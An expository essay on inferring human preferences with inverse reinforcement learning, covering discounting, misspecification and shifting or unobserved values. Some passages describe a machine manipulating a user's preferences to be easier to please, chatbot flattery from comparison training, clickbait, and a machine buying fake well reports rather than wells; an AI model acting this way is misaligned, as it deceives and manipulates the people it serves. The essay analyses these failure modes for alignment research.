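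By contrast, a person who follows Skalse and Abate's worst-case rule has no utility function, no matter how much information the state includes. Suppose that a coin toss decides between WW and FF. The expected numbers of working days and family days are both 1. The rule compares expected scores, so it ranks the toss as equal to WF, even though WW and FF are the worst possible plans. Independence requires a toss between two equally bad plans to be just as bad as either, so the rule violates independence.

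The woman might value the coin toss differently, because it is certain to leave her with only one kind of day. If she takes the lower score of each possible result and then averages, the coin toss is worth 0. She then has a utility function over histories, and a larger state is enough. Her ranking of the four plans is the same either way, so an observer can tell which kind of person she is only from her attitude to gambles.

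The mother's limit raises the same question. If she wants two family days in every week, a state that counts the family days so far solves the problem. If she wants an average of two, her preferences violate independence. She prefers a week with two family days and five working days to a week with seven working days. Now suppose that, whichever week she chooses, a coin toss decides whether she gets it or a week spent entirely with her family. The first gamble averages 4.5 family days and 2.5 working days, and the second averages 3.5 of each. Both meet her limit, so she now prefers the second, which has more work. Bowling and colleagues give a similar reversal for constrained goals and show that such goals can also violate continuity.

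A strict priority satisfies independence but violates continuity, as the refusal to risk death for a better cup of tea did. Few people can have such a priority in everything they do. If a father put his child's safety strictly before convenience, convenience would hardly ever affect his choices, because almost any trip out of the house changes the child's risk slightly.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss someone who subtracts a penalty for variance from her expected return. She first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, she adds whichever amount brings the total to exactly 1, which requires a policy that depends on the first result. They attribute the failure to temporal $\gamma$-indifference and conclude that a larger state repairs it. This is right about her best policy but not about her whole ranking. With a penalty of three times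 the variance, she values a certain 0 at 0, a certain 1 at 1, and an even chance of each at $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$. She therefore prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, even though she prefers 1 to 0, which violates independence.

| How the person ranks plans | Von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms that fail | Does recording the whole past allow a scalar reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a concave function of the return | None | Yes |
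| Average of each result's lower score | None | Yes |
| Lower of two expected scores | Independence | No |
| Number of expected scores that reach a set level | Independence, sometimes continuity | No |
| Expected return minus a variance penalty | Independence | No |
| A limit on one expected score, then the most of the other | Independence and continuity | No |
| Strict priority between expected scores | Continuity | No |

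### What a larger state costs

Even where a larger state works in principle, it can require far more data. If a person chooses between work and family once a day for a week, a reward that depends on the day and the act is specified by 14 numbers. A reward that also depends on everything the person has done since Monday is specified by 254. Over a 30-day month, the first kind of reward takes 60 numbers and the second takes more than two billion. Abel and colleagues chose to study Markovian rewards partly because of this growth.

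A good summary of the past greatly reduces how many numbers the reward needs. If the state contains only the day and the number of family days so far, the reward has 56 numbers for a week and 930 for a month. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares several compact ways of describing goals that depend on the past. It finds that three of them can express a preference for two different actions over the same action twice. The first is a reward machine, which switches from one reward to another when certain events occur. The second applies a non-linear function to the total return, and the third states the goal as a logical formula about the sequence of events.

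Each of these requires someone to know which part of the past matters. A count of family days is enough for the mother, but not for someone who also dislikes working more than four days in a row. An observer who is unsure could include the whole history in the state, but then a person is never in the same state twice. The observer sees only one choice in each state and can learn about other states only by assuming that some histories are alike, which again requires deciding which part of the past matters.

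A larger state also makes the reward harder to identify, because it allows more potential shaping. For the two-day plan, we could give no reward on the first day and 1 for a different act on the second, or we could add a bonus of 1 for working on the first day and take it back on the second. We can't tell these two rewards apart by observing two-day plans.

Now suppose the second day may be cancelled. Under the first reward, it doesn't matter what she does on the first day, but under the second she should work. This particular ambiguity doesn't arise with the smaller state, which contains only the day. Both acts then lead to the same second day, so under the Boltzmann model with a known $\beta$, her first-day choices determine the gap between the two first-day rewards.

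### Inferring several rewards

Researchers have also tried to infer several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of rewards that picks it out. In the two-day case, we can require at least one working day and at least one family day. WF and FW are the only fixed plans that meet both requirements. The separate limits help because adding the two rewards together would bring back the original problem.

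The most developed recent method does add values together, with a weight on each. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) start from a list of named values, such as efficiency and sustainability for a driver. Experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time and report how much better one route is, and a neural network learns a reward for that value from their answers. The researchers then apply maximum-entropy IRL to a particular driver's observed behavior to find the weights that the driver gives to the values, adjusting them until the predicted policy takes each action in each state about as often as the driver does.

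The experts have to report amounts because the relative scale of the values affects every trade-off between them. In one example, a city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway even though it is slower. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the network fits exact answers perfectly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the routes, it recovers every route's score up to a shared constant. If the score is a weighted sum of $p$ known features, $p+1$ well-chosen routes are enough to recover it for every route. The researchers expect to need many more in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether the score has this form or which routes to compare.

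Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professional practice against saving as many lives as possible. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments, and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. These three values are correlated across roads, which makes their weights harder to separate. The simulated people all choose by weighted sums of their values, so the tests can show whether the method finds such weights when they exist, but not whether real people have them. The researchers call the weighted-sum assumption strict and plan to check how well their model represents human decisions in real situations.

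Suppose a driver always takes the quicker route and considers fuel only when two routes take equally long. She takes the city route because it is quicker. A weighted sum of efficiency and sustainability can reproduce this choice only if efficiency has more than 73% of the weight. If she later chooses a route that gains 0.1 on efficiency and loses 2 on sustainability, the weight must be above 95%. More extreme choices require a weight even closer to 100%, but at 100% fuel would no longer break ties. The inferred weight therefore depends on which routes she faced.

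Drago and colleagues also rely on a sum, though they let people label two courses of behaviour as incomparable. Their model scores four possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The score for "first is better" is half the sum of the differences in utility on each aim, and the score for "incomparable" grows with the spread of those differences. With two aims and one plausible choice of settings, if the first option is better by 3 on both aims, the model gives "first is better" a probability of 84%. If it is better by 3 on one aim and worse by 3 on the other, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 94%.

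This model suits a person who has no rule for combining her aims, but the woman with two days to plan has one. She never needs the "incomparable" label, and she always prefers a mixed plan to an unmixed one. If each aim's utility is a sum of daily rewards, then so is the total over all the aims, and the two-day equation applies to it. So the model can't make her actual answer more likely than its opposite for all four pairs of a mixed and an unmixed plan. The model also requires the number of aims in advance. Finding the smallest number that fits a given partial ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

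Benavoli and colleagues represent strict priorities with lexicographic utilities, which are lists of numbers compared in order, so that a later number matters only if all the earlier ones tie. They want a machine to put obeying a shutdown instruction ahead of any task, and they argue that no finite difference in utility can guarantee this. They also say that such a priority is hard to learn from preference data, and in their solution the designers impose it.

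Algorithms already exist for training a machine to follow particular priorities and constraints, and Skalse and Abate explain how standard training methods could handle any rule that is a smooth function of the expected returns. Inferring the rule from behaviour is harder, because different rules can fit all the behaviour observed. A ranking by the lower of the woman's two scores and a ranking by the sum of the scores' square roots fit her two-day choices equally well. But if she had to choose between one day of each and five days of work, the first rule would rank one day of each higher, by 1 to 0, and the second would rank five days of work higher, by 2.24 to 2.

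## A person whose preferences shift over time

A runner can go to a party on Thursday evening, which is worth 6 to him, or rest and run a good race on Friday, which is worth 10. On Sunday he plans to skip the party, but on Thursday he goes, although he has learned nothing new since.

Psychologists often explain such reversals with hyperbolic discounting. In the simplest version, a person divides the value of a future event by one plus the delay in days. If Sunday is day 0, the party falls on day 4 and the race on day 5.

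| Seen from | Party | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday (day 0) | 6/5 = 1.20 | 10/6 = 1.67 |
| Wednesday (day 3) | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Thursday (day 4) | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/2 = 5.00 |

IRL normally assumes exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor $\gamma$ for each day of delay. An exponential discounter prefers the race on Sunday only if $10\gamma^5 > 6\gamma^4$, which requires $\gamma$ above 0.6, and prefers the party on Thursday only if $6 > 10\gamma$, which requires $\gamma$ below 0.6, so no single $\gamma$ fits both preferences. Different rewards wouldn't help, because the four extra days of waiting multiply both values by $\gamma^4$, which can't change their order.

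An IRL algorithm will still find a best fit. If the runner's choices follow the Boltzmann formula, applied to his hyperbolic values with $\beta = 1$, he chooses the race 61% of the time on Sundays and 27% of the time on Thursdays. An exponential model with $\gamma = 0.9$, fitted to equally many choices from each day, predicts 43% and 39%. A machine relying on this fit would accept the party invitation for him on Sunday, when he usually prefers the race. If the data had more than about three Sunday choices for every Thursday choice, the best fit would favour the race on both days.

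Recording the day in the state doesn't solve the problem. If the reward for a Thursday party goes up, an exponential planner takes the increase into account on Sunday too. The runner's ranking of the two events depends on the day he compares them, and a reward function has no input for that. A reward for signing up for the race could fit his behaviour, but it would only restate that he signs up.

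### Inferring preferences and impatience together

Another approach is to put hyperbolic discounting into the behavioural model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for someone who chooses with Boltzmann noise. The expected utility of action $a$ in state $s$, at a delay of $d$ steps from the present, is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\bigr],$$

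where $k$ sets how steeply the person discounts, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the person expects to take there. A naive person expects to weigh things tomorrow as they weigh them today, and so misjudges $a'$. A sophisticated person knows that tomorrow's temptations will feel immediate when tomorrow comes.

Naive and sophisticated people can end up doing the same task on very different days. Suppose a tedious task is worth $-1$ on the day someone does it and $2.6$ the day after, and can be done on any day from 1 to 9. With $k = 1$, doing it today is worth $-1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30$, and doing it tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37$. A naive person therefore puts it off each day, expecting to do it the next, until day 9. A sophisticated person works backwards from day 9, when she knows she would do the task. On days 7 and 8 she would rather wait for day 9, but on day 6 the three-day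 wait is worth only 0.27, so she would do the task then. By the same reasoning, she would rather do it on day 3 than wait for day 6, so she waits through days 1 and 2 and does it on day 3. Someone who discounts exponentially would do the task on day 1 if it was worth doing, and would never do it otherwise.

Steinhardt and Evans ran IRL on a similar case, in which a woman finishes a task on the last of nine days. One algorithm modeled her as optimal apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the task, the algorithm treated the whole record as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A second algorithm, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned that hypothesis a high probability.

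Evans and colleagues infer the person's utilities, beliefs, discounting, noise and type (naive, sophisticated or neither) together. They start with uniform probabilities over a range of values for each and update them on the observed actions. They test this on a small map with a vegetarian café, two branches of a doughnut shop and a noodle shop. Each place has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so doughnuts can be tempting when the person is near the shop.

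One walker sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she is naive, meaning she didn't foresee the temptation, she must value the café more than doughnuts, or she would not have headed for it, but not by enough to resist them when she passed the shop. Another walker reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. She may be sophisticated, meaning she foresaw the temptation and chose her route to avoid it. But if the noodle shop on that route is closed, she may instead have been heading there, unaware that it was closed.

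In one test, a walker visits the doughnut shop twice and takes the long route to the café once. Evans and colleagues' algorithm gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise.

They compared these inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The 95% interval of 7 points either way includes an even split, so this is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café, though it suggests that they don't simply count visits. In another experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen her choose the café before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. When people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, they more often mentioned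 false beliefs or a liking for one of the places. The algorithm had the same three leading explanations in both cases.

These experiments test whether the algorithm's inferences match those of human observers. The walkers were fictional, so nobody could check either set of inferences against a walker's real preferences. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority.

### One utility function or two

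Evans and colleagues treat the person's preferences as the utilities before discounting, which are 10 and 6 for the runner. On this view he has one utility function, and discounting is a fault in how he acts on it. He learned nothing new, which supports this view, and a decision to avoid friends who might invite him on Thursday would support it too. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that a machine advising someone could do good by correcting such inconsistencies.

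But ranking options by undiscounted utility can contradict the runner's preferences at every point in time. Suppose the party is on Monday and would cost him Friday's race. On Sunday, the party is worth $6/2 = 3$ and the race 1.67. On Monday, the party is worth 6 and the race 2. He prefers the party on both days, so there is no inconsistency to correct, yet the race has the higher undiscounted utility, 10 against 6. A machine that maximises undiscounted utility will therefore keep him at home. To justify this, we would have to assume that caring less about later events is itself a mistake.

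He may instead have two utility functions, one on Sunday and another on Thursday. Each can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms even though they rank the same two events differently. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) mentions economic models of this kind, in which a person consists of a short-term self and a long-term self. Other models use a single preference relation over menus of options, so someone can prefer a Thursday with no invitations to one on which he has to refuse an invitation.

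Watching the runner avoid his friends wouldn't show whether he foresees his own mistake or his Sunday self is trying to get its way over his Thursday self, because he would avoid them in either case. Separating his values from his biases requires an assumption that we can't get from his behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in general.

Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would keep smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many circumstances. They still think an assistant should avoid promoting his habit, for instance by offering him cigarettes at random moments. They base this judgement on what people know about addiction, and an algorithm would not reach it from a record of his choices alone. One could reply that he does want to smoke and is wrong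 only in thinking he doesn't.

### How wrong a model can be

Even an analyst who settles these questions will get some details of the behavioural model wrong. The discount rate is one example, because estimates of it vary widely across studies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how much such errors matter.

Like Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, a behavioural model here is a function from reward functions to policies. The analyst assumes the model $f$, but the person follows $g$. If the person's reward function is $R^*$, the algorithm receives $g(R^*)$ and returns some reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if $R_h$ is always within $\epsilon$ of $R^*$. The full definition also requires that the same bound hold when the person does follow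 $f$, that $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ produces, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.

The distance ignores potential shaping, redistribution of reward among possible results, and scale. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked only whether the inferred reward was equivalent to the true one, a test that does not separate small errors from large ones.

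For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ exactly when the person behaves as $f$ predicts for some reward at most $\epsilon$ from the real one. Such a model is therefore robust to biases equivalent to a small change in what the person wants, and to no others.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the person's policy may differ even slightly from the predicted one, no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that the inferred reward is within any distance below 1 of the true reward. Both noisy models are continuous. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee 51% of the time has almost the same policy as someone who chooses it 49% of the time, but the rewards inferred for them are opposites.

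This measure counts reversing a slight preference as just as bad as reversing a strong one. If the tea drinker has only a slight preference, a machine that gets it backwards does little harm. But the same 51% could come from someone who strongly prefers tea and chooses very carelessly.

A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the inferred reward, but a wrong discount factor can distort it much more. Suppose someone can give up 95 today to get 100 tomorrow, and her true factor is 0.95. Since $-95 + 0.95 \times 100 = 0$, she is indifferent and saves half the time. An observer who knows these amounts but assumes a factor of 0.9 calculates that saving leaves her 5 worse off. To explain why she still saves half the time, he infers that she gets an extra reward of 5 from saving itself.

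If the amounts are ten times as large, the invented reward is 50. Her behaviour is the same for any amounts in this proportion, so the invented reward can outweigh everything she cares about, even when the two factors are very close. Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the assumed factor differs from the true one, the model isn't $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5. (Two rewards at right angles, once standardised, are 0.71 apart.) The theorem applies to all three standard models, in any environment where actions affect what happens next. A similar theorem holds when the observer is wrong about the environment's transition probabilities.

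The observer's errors can cancel on the saver's original options. If his machine also plans with a factor of 0.9, it will reproduce her indifference between them. But if she is then offered 107 in two days for 95 today, the machine would refuse the deal for her, because the inferred reward and the wrong factor value it at $-90 + 0.81 \times 107 = -3.3$. She would take it, since it is worth $-95 + 0.9025 \times 107 = 1.6$ with her own factor.

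These theorems concern the worst case over a very large set of reward functions. An analyst who could exclude the rewards with huge offsetting amounts might get a better guarantee, but would have to be sure that the true reward was not among them. In practice, a better model does seem to help. In experiments cited by Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that misspecified models of human bias led to large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the models improved. It is still unknown whether the theorem on discounting has a counterpart for people who discount hyperbolically.

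### Whose reward function counts

The runner's two rankings follow from a fixed rule, so someone who knows the rule can predict both. People also change in more lasting ways, sometimes because of the machine meant to serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman with health problems who tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food.

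A person whose preferences shift can be modeled by adding a "cognitive state" $\theta$ to the Markov decision process, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates events. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the machine's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

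In the paper's main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If the machine adds up his ratings as he gives them, then over three or more steps the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him the theories. If it uses only his original reward function, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learned his preferences, the best policy under the same rule is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever stops.

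Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Which reward function evaluates a step | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person has at that step | Favours changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | The one the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The one the person started with | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
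| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Can't help people improve on that course, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current one, but the machine may not alter how the person changes | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking one step ahead | Can still favour influence, and limits what the machine can do |
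| Privileged reward | One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

They suggest that recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to the real-time rule, and that the standard way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles the final-reward rule. They think this training may lead chatbots to flatter users.

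A machine that follows the initial-reward rule can still change a person's preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he dislikes the life. A machine that serves his initial reward function will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, though by then he rates every further step at −10.

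Shortening the machine's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of problems in which a person can change from one reward function to another but not back. They prove that, with a long enough horizon, the real-time rule favours influencing the person if their average rating after the change can be higher than the best average before it. A shorter horizon removes that incentive but introduces others. For example, clickbait raises engagement today and erodes trust later, so only a machine that doesn't account for the loss of trust will choose it.

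The numbers alone don't show which rule is right. If Bob's ratings described a boy who dreads his first swimming lesson and then loves to swim, converting him would look like good teaching. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story can change the judgment even when the mathematics stays the same. They add that including $\theta$ in the state would give the machine an ordinary decision process but wouldn't settle whose evaluations should count.

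Their eighth rule, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if no possible version of the person rates it below inaction and no other policy would be better for one version without being worse for another. This caution is appealing, but inaction isn't always neutral. If we treat the runner's Sunday and Thursday rankings as two reward functions, helping him keep his plan scores below inaction on the Thursday one. The machine therefore can't help, and he goes to the party. The rule favors his Thursday preference because that is the one he acts on if nobody intervenes.

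Carroll and colleagues' examples prove that each fault can occur, but they don't show how often it would occur with real people. In the examples, the machine already knows all the person's reward functions and how they change, so better inference would not remove the difficulty. But the researchers point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count, and they hope that machines can do the same.

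### Preferences that form in the act of choosing

All of these rules assume that the person has a reward function at any given moment. Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of psychology to argue that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one. In a well-known experiment, people were more favourable to a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, although the probabilities were the same. People's apparent preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

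A utility function of outcomes can't produce both answers about the treatment, because the outcomes are the same. We could add the wording to the function's input, much as we added the morning's drink to the state. The function would then fit both answers, but it wouldn't determine which wording a machine should use when it has to act.

Choosing can also change what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran report that people tend to value an option more after choosing it and to value the rejected one less, especially if their original preference was weak or uncertain. Imagine two people who begin with no preference between tea and coffee and come to like each drink a little more whenever they choose it. One happens to choose tea on the first morning and the other coffee. A year later, each chooses that same drink 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, IRL infers a utility gap of about 1 for both, in opposite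 directions. Each inference is right about the person's present habits, but the preference didn't exist when the observer started watching. If the machine making the inference had handed out the first drink, it would have helped create the preference it later inferred.

People may still have stable values to learn. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite research in which people from many cultures organised their values around the same few dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and these lasted longer than particular wants. But such values don't determine which treatment or drink to choose. The evidence about framing and choice is a bigger problem for IRL in the detailed, everyday decisions it usually learns from.

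Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should judge a machine by how it affects the way people's preferences develop, for instance by whether people endorse the changes on reflection. This addresses the machine's influence directly, but somebody still has to decide which developments are good, as with the privileged reward in Carroll and colleagues' list.

### Someone who is still learning what they like

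Sometimes a person's choices change because they are finding out what they want. Someone new to films may watch every genre before she discovers she likes thrillers most. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices without seeing the reward she experiences from each one.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, model the learner in two ways. In the weaker model, she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her total regret may keep growing but her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

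With this model, the observer can learn which option is best for her. He predicts that whatever she chose last time has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, so he chooses the same option. If rewards are between 0 and 1, his total loss is at most her regret plus 1. If there are several states, he copies her last choice in each state, and his loss is at most her regret plus the number of states.

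The observer can't learn the rest of the person's reward function. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She has no regret whether she likes only thrillers or likes all genres equally, so the observer wouldn't know whether she would mind if thrillers became unavailable. The researchers prove that for any method of inference, there is some no-regret learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to the number of choices.

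The stronger model assumes that she chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to her current estimates of how much she likes each option, and that these estimates approach the truth. The observer can then learn from her less common choices too, by calculating how often she has chosen each option and finding the rewards for which the Boltzmann model predicts those frequencies.

For example, a viewer might choose evenly between comedies and thrillers for 20 evenings, and then choose thrillers 88% of the time. After 100 evenings, thrillers make up about 80% of the record. With $\beta = 1$, the inferred utility gap is 1.41, while the true gap is 2. After 1,000 evenings, the inferred gap is 1.92, because the early exploration makes up less of the record.

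The researchers prove a general bound on this error. If her own total error after $T$ choices grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, and none of her choice probabilities gets close to zero, the observer's total error grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$ by at most a logarithmic factor, so his average error shrinks towards zero. The bound applies only after she has tried every option, and it is weak for options she rarely takes. The observer must know $\beta$. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that he can also learn to predict the choice probabilities that follow from her true rewards. They acknowledge that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning.

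Both models assume that the viewer's reward function stays the same while her knowledge of it improves, but her choices can't confirm this. If she watched comedies and thrillers equally often in spring and mostly thrillers by autumn, she may have discovered a taste she already had, or her taste may have changed. In the first case, her autumn choices are the better guide to what would have pleased her in spring. In the second, comedies may have been just as good for her as thrillers in spring, and averaging her choices over the two seasons would misdescribe her taste in both.

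A machine could ask whether she wishes she had watched thrillers from the start. She would probably say yes if she had discovered a taste she already had, but if her taste had changed, she might say that she enjoyed the comedies when she saw them. This test works only if her memory of those evenings hasn't changed along with her taste.

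## A person who cares about things they never observe

The film viewer eventually finds out how much she enjoys thrillers. But a donor who pays for wells in a country she will never visit learns about them only from a report with photographs that the charity sends her once a year. She wants the people there to have clean water, not just to read that they do.

Her preferences can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and her utility function can be as simple as the number of working wells. Unlike in some of the earlier cases, her values can be expressed as a number, but an observer has to decide what that number depends on. The right quantity may be missing from the record of her behaviour, or even from the observer's own model of the world.

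### Ranking worlds from pictures

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines a machine meant to learn his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Unless the machine has already learned that this matters to him, he probably won't notice it in the pictures, and he will rank that world about as high as the same world without the genocide. Any pictures of mass graves will probably come from news broadcasts. He will rank the worlds in those pictures low, and the machine may infer that he objects to mass graves in the news, in which case it would rank unreported genocides above reported ones.

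Asking him to rank the machine's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem. He can't work out all the effects of an action, and his beliefs may be too inaccurate to predict them. Some actions may not fit into his picture of the world at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

Wentworth replaces himself with an ideal reasoner to show that the problem doesn't come from human irrationality. The reasoner has a causal model of the world with variables $X$ and picks the action that maximises the expected value of $u(X)$. Most of these variables are latent. The reasoner has to infer even a tree, because the eye receives only light. The function $u$ depends on the true values of the variables, not on the reasoner's estimates. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and want this to be true even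 if they will never find out.

The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in someone else's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. Part of the problem is to work out what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks this is difficult because people value the actual state of the world, but in terms of their own concepts, some of which may not match anything. He calls it a "type error" to talk of values being satisfied outside the model that defines them. A machine that adopts the person's model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but the person's values may not be defined in a better model.

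### Wells and reports

Suppose an observer considers two reward functions for the donor. One gives 1 for each working well, and the other gives 1 for each report of a working well. As long as the charities are honest, the two totals are the same whatever she does. If one charity would dig three working wells with her money and another would dig four, giving to the second earns 1 more under both functions, so the Boltzmann model predicts the same donations under both.

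The two rewards can lead a machine to do very different things. Suppose it has $10,000 to spend for her, a well costs $2,500 and a convincing fake report costs $50. It will dig four wells if it maximises wells, but fake 200 reports and dig nothing if it maximises reports. A machine that didn't know how to fake reports would dig four wells under either reward, so the observer's error does no harm until the machine gets better at maximising.

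Watching more donations of the same kind doesn't help the observer tell the two rewards apart. Each donation is equally probable under both, so an observer who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of wells still has those odds after a thousand donations. Her reward function is therefore only partially identifiable, and as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, a better estimation method wouldn't change that.

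*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the curvature of the learner's loss to measure how much can be learned. Curvature here means how sharply the fit worsens as the assumed reward moves away from the true one. Where it is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough to recover the true reward. This can happen because of potential shaping, or because two rewards differ only at states the person can't reach. As long as the charities are honest, the person can't reach a state where a well is reported but doesn't exist.

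Occasional false reports don't help by themselves. Suppose the donor believes that 95% of all reports are true. If she values wells, a report is worth 0.95 to her, and she will choose exactly as someone would who valued each report at 0.95 for its own sake. In general, if she cares about $W$ and observes $o$ after taking action $a$, then

$$u'(o,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(W) \mid o, a\bigr]$$

is a utility function of her actions and observations that leads to the same choices as $u$. But the expectation depends on her beliefs. If she learns that a charity has been faking its reports, $u'$ changes, whereas someone who values reports for their own sake has no reason to change her mind.

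### Paying for an audit

Suppose charity A promises four wells for her $10,000 and charity B promises three. She knows that B is honest. She thinks there is a 60% chance that A is honest too, and that otherwise it will dig nothing and send four false reports. If she cares about reports, she will give to A. If she cares about wells, she will give to B, because she expects $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ wells from A and 3 from B.

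She could first pay an auditor $1,000 to find out whether A is honest. The remaining $9,000 would buy 3.6 wells from A or 2.7 from B, counting fractions of a well. With the audit, she can expect $0.6 \times 3.6 + 0.4 \times 2.7 = 3.24$ wells, more than the 3 she can expect without it, so the audit is worth paying for. A donor who cares about reports would refuse the audit, because she would get at most 3.6 reports instead of 4.

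The audit helps the observer because it breaks the link between wells and reports. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the same idea by letting the learner choose the environments in which the person acts. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that if the transition probabilities of the observed environments are linearly independent, the inferred reward will transfer to new environments even if the observer can't fully identify it.

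However, a donor who refuses the audit may still care about wells. If she thinks A is 95% likely to be honest, she expects 3.8 wells from giving to A without an audit and only about 3.6 if she pays for the audit first. She will pay for it only if she thinks the chance that A is honest is between about 33% and 87%. The observer therefore cannot interpret her refusal without knowing what she believes.

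She might instead care only about believing that the wells exist. She would still pay for the audit. If she expects to respond to evidence correctly, the number of wells she expects to believe in later equals the number she expects to exist, which is 3.24 with the audit. Caring about the wells and caring about believing in them lead to different choices only when an action would make her later beliefs misleading by her present standards. For example, she could keep the money and take a drug that makes her remember having paid for wells. Hardly anyone faces such a choice, so it won't appear in the record, but a machine that controls what information reaches her could mislead her in this way every day.

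The observer could ask for her reasons. As Armstrong pointed out, speaking is one more action to interpret. But if the observer assumes that she is sincere and understands her own motives, "I want them to have clean water" is evidence against both alternatives. He would still have to work out what she means by clean water.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Evans and colleagues' algorithm already allowed for a walker who didn't know that the noodle shop was closed. For a goal $g$, beliefs $b$ and actions $a$, methods of this kind calculate

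$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(b)\,P(a \mid g, b).$$

Suppose the observer thinks the donor is equally likely to care about wells or reports, and equally likely to trust A at 60% or at 95%. She gives to A without an audit. If she never makes mistakes, this rules out only the combination in which she cares about wells and trusts A at 60%. The other three combinations remain equally likely, so the probability that she cares about wells falls from 1/2 to 1/3. It returns to 1/2 if the observer then learns that she trusts A at 95%, and falls to zero if he learns that she trusts A at 60%.

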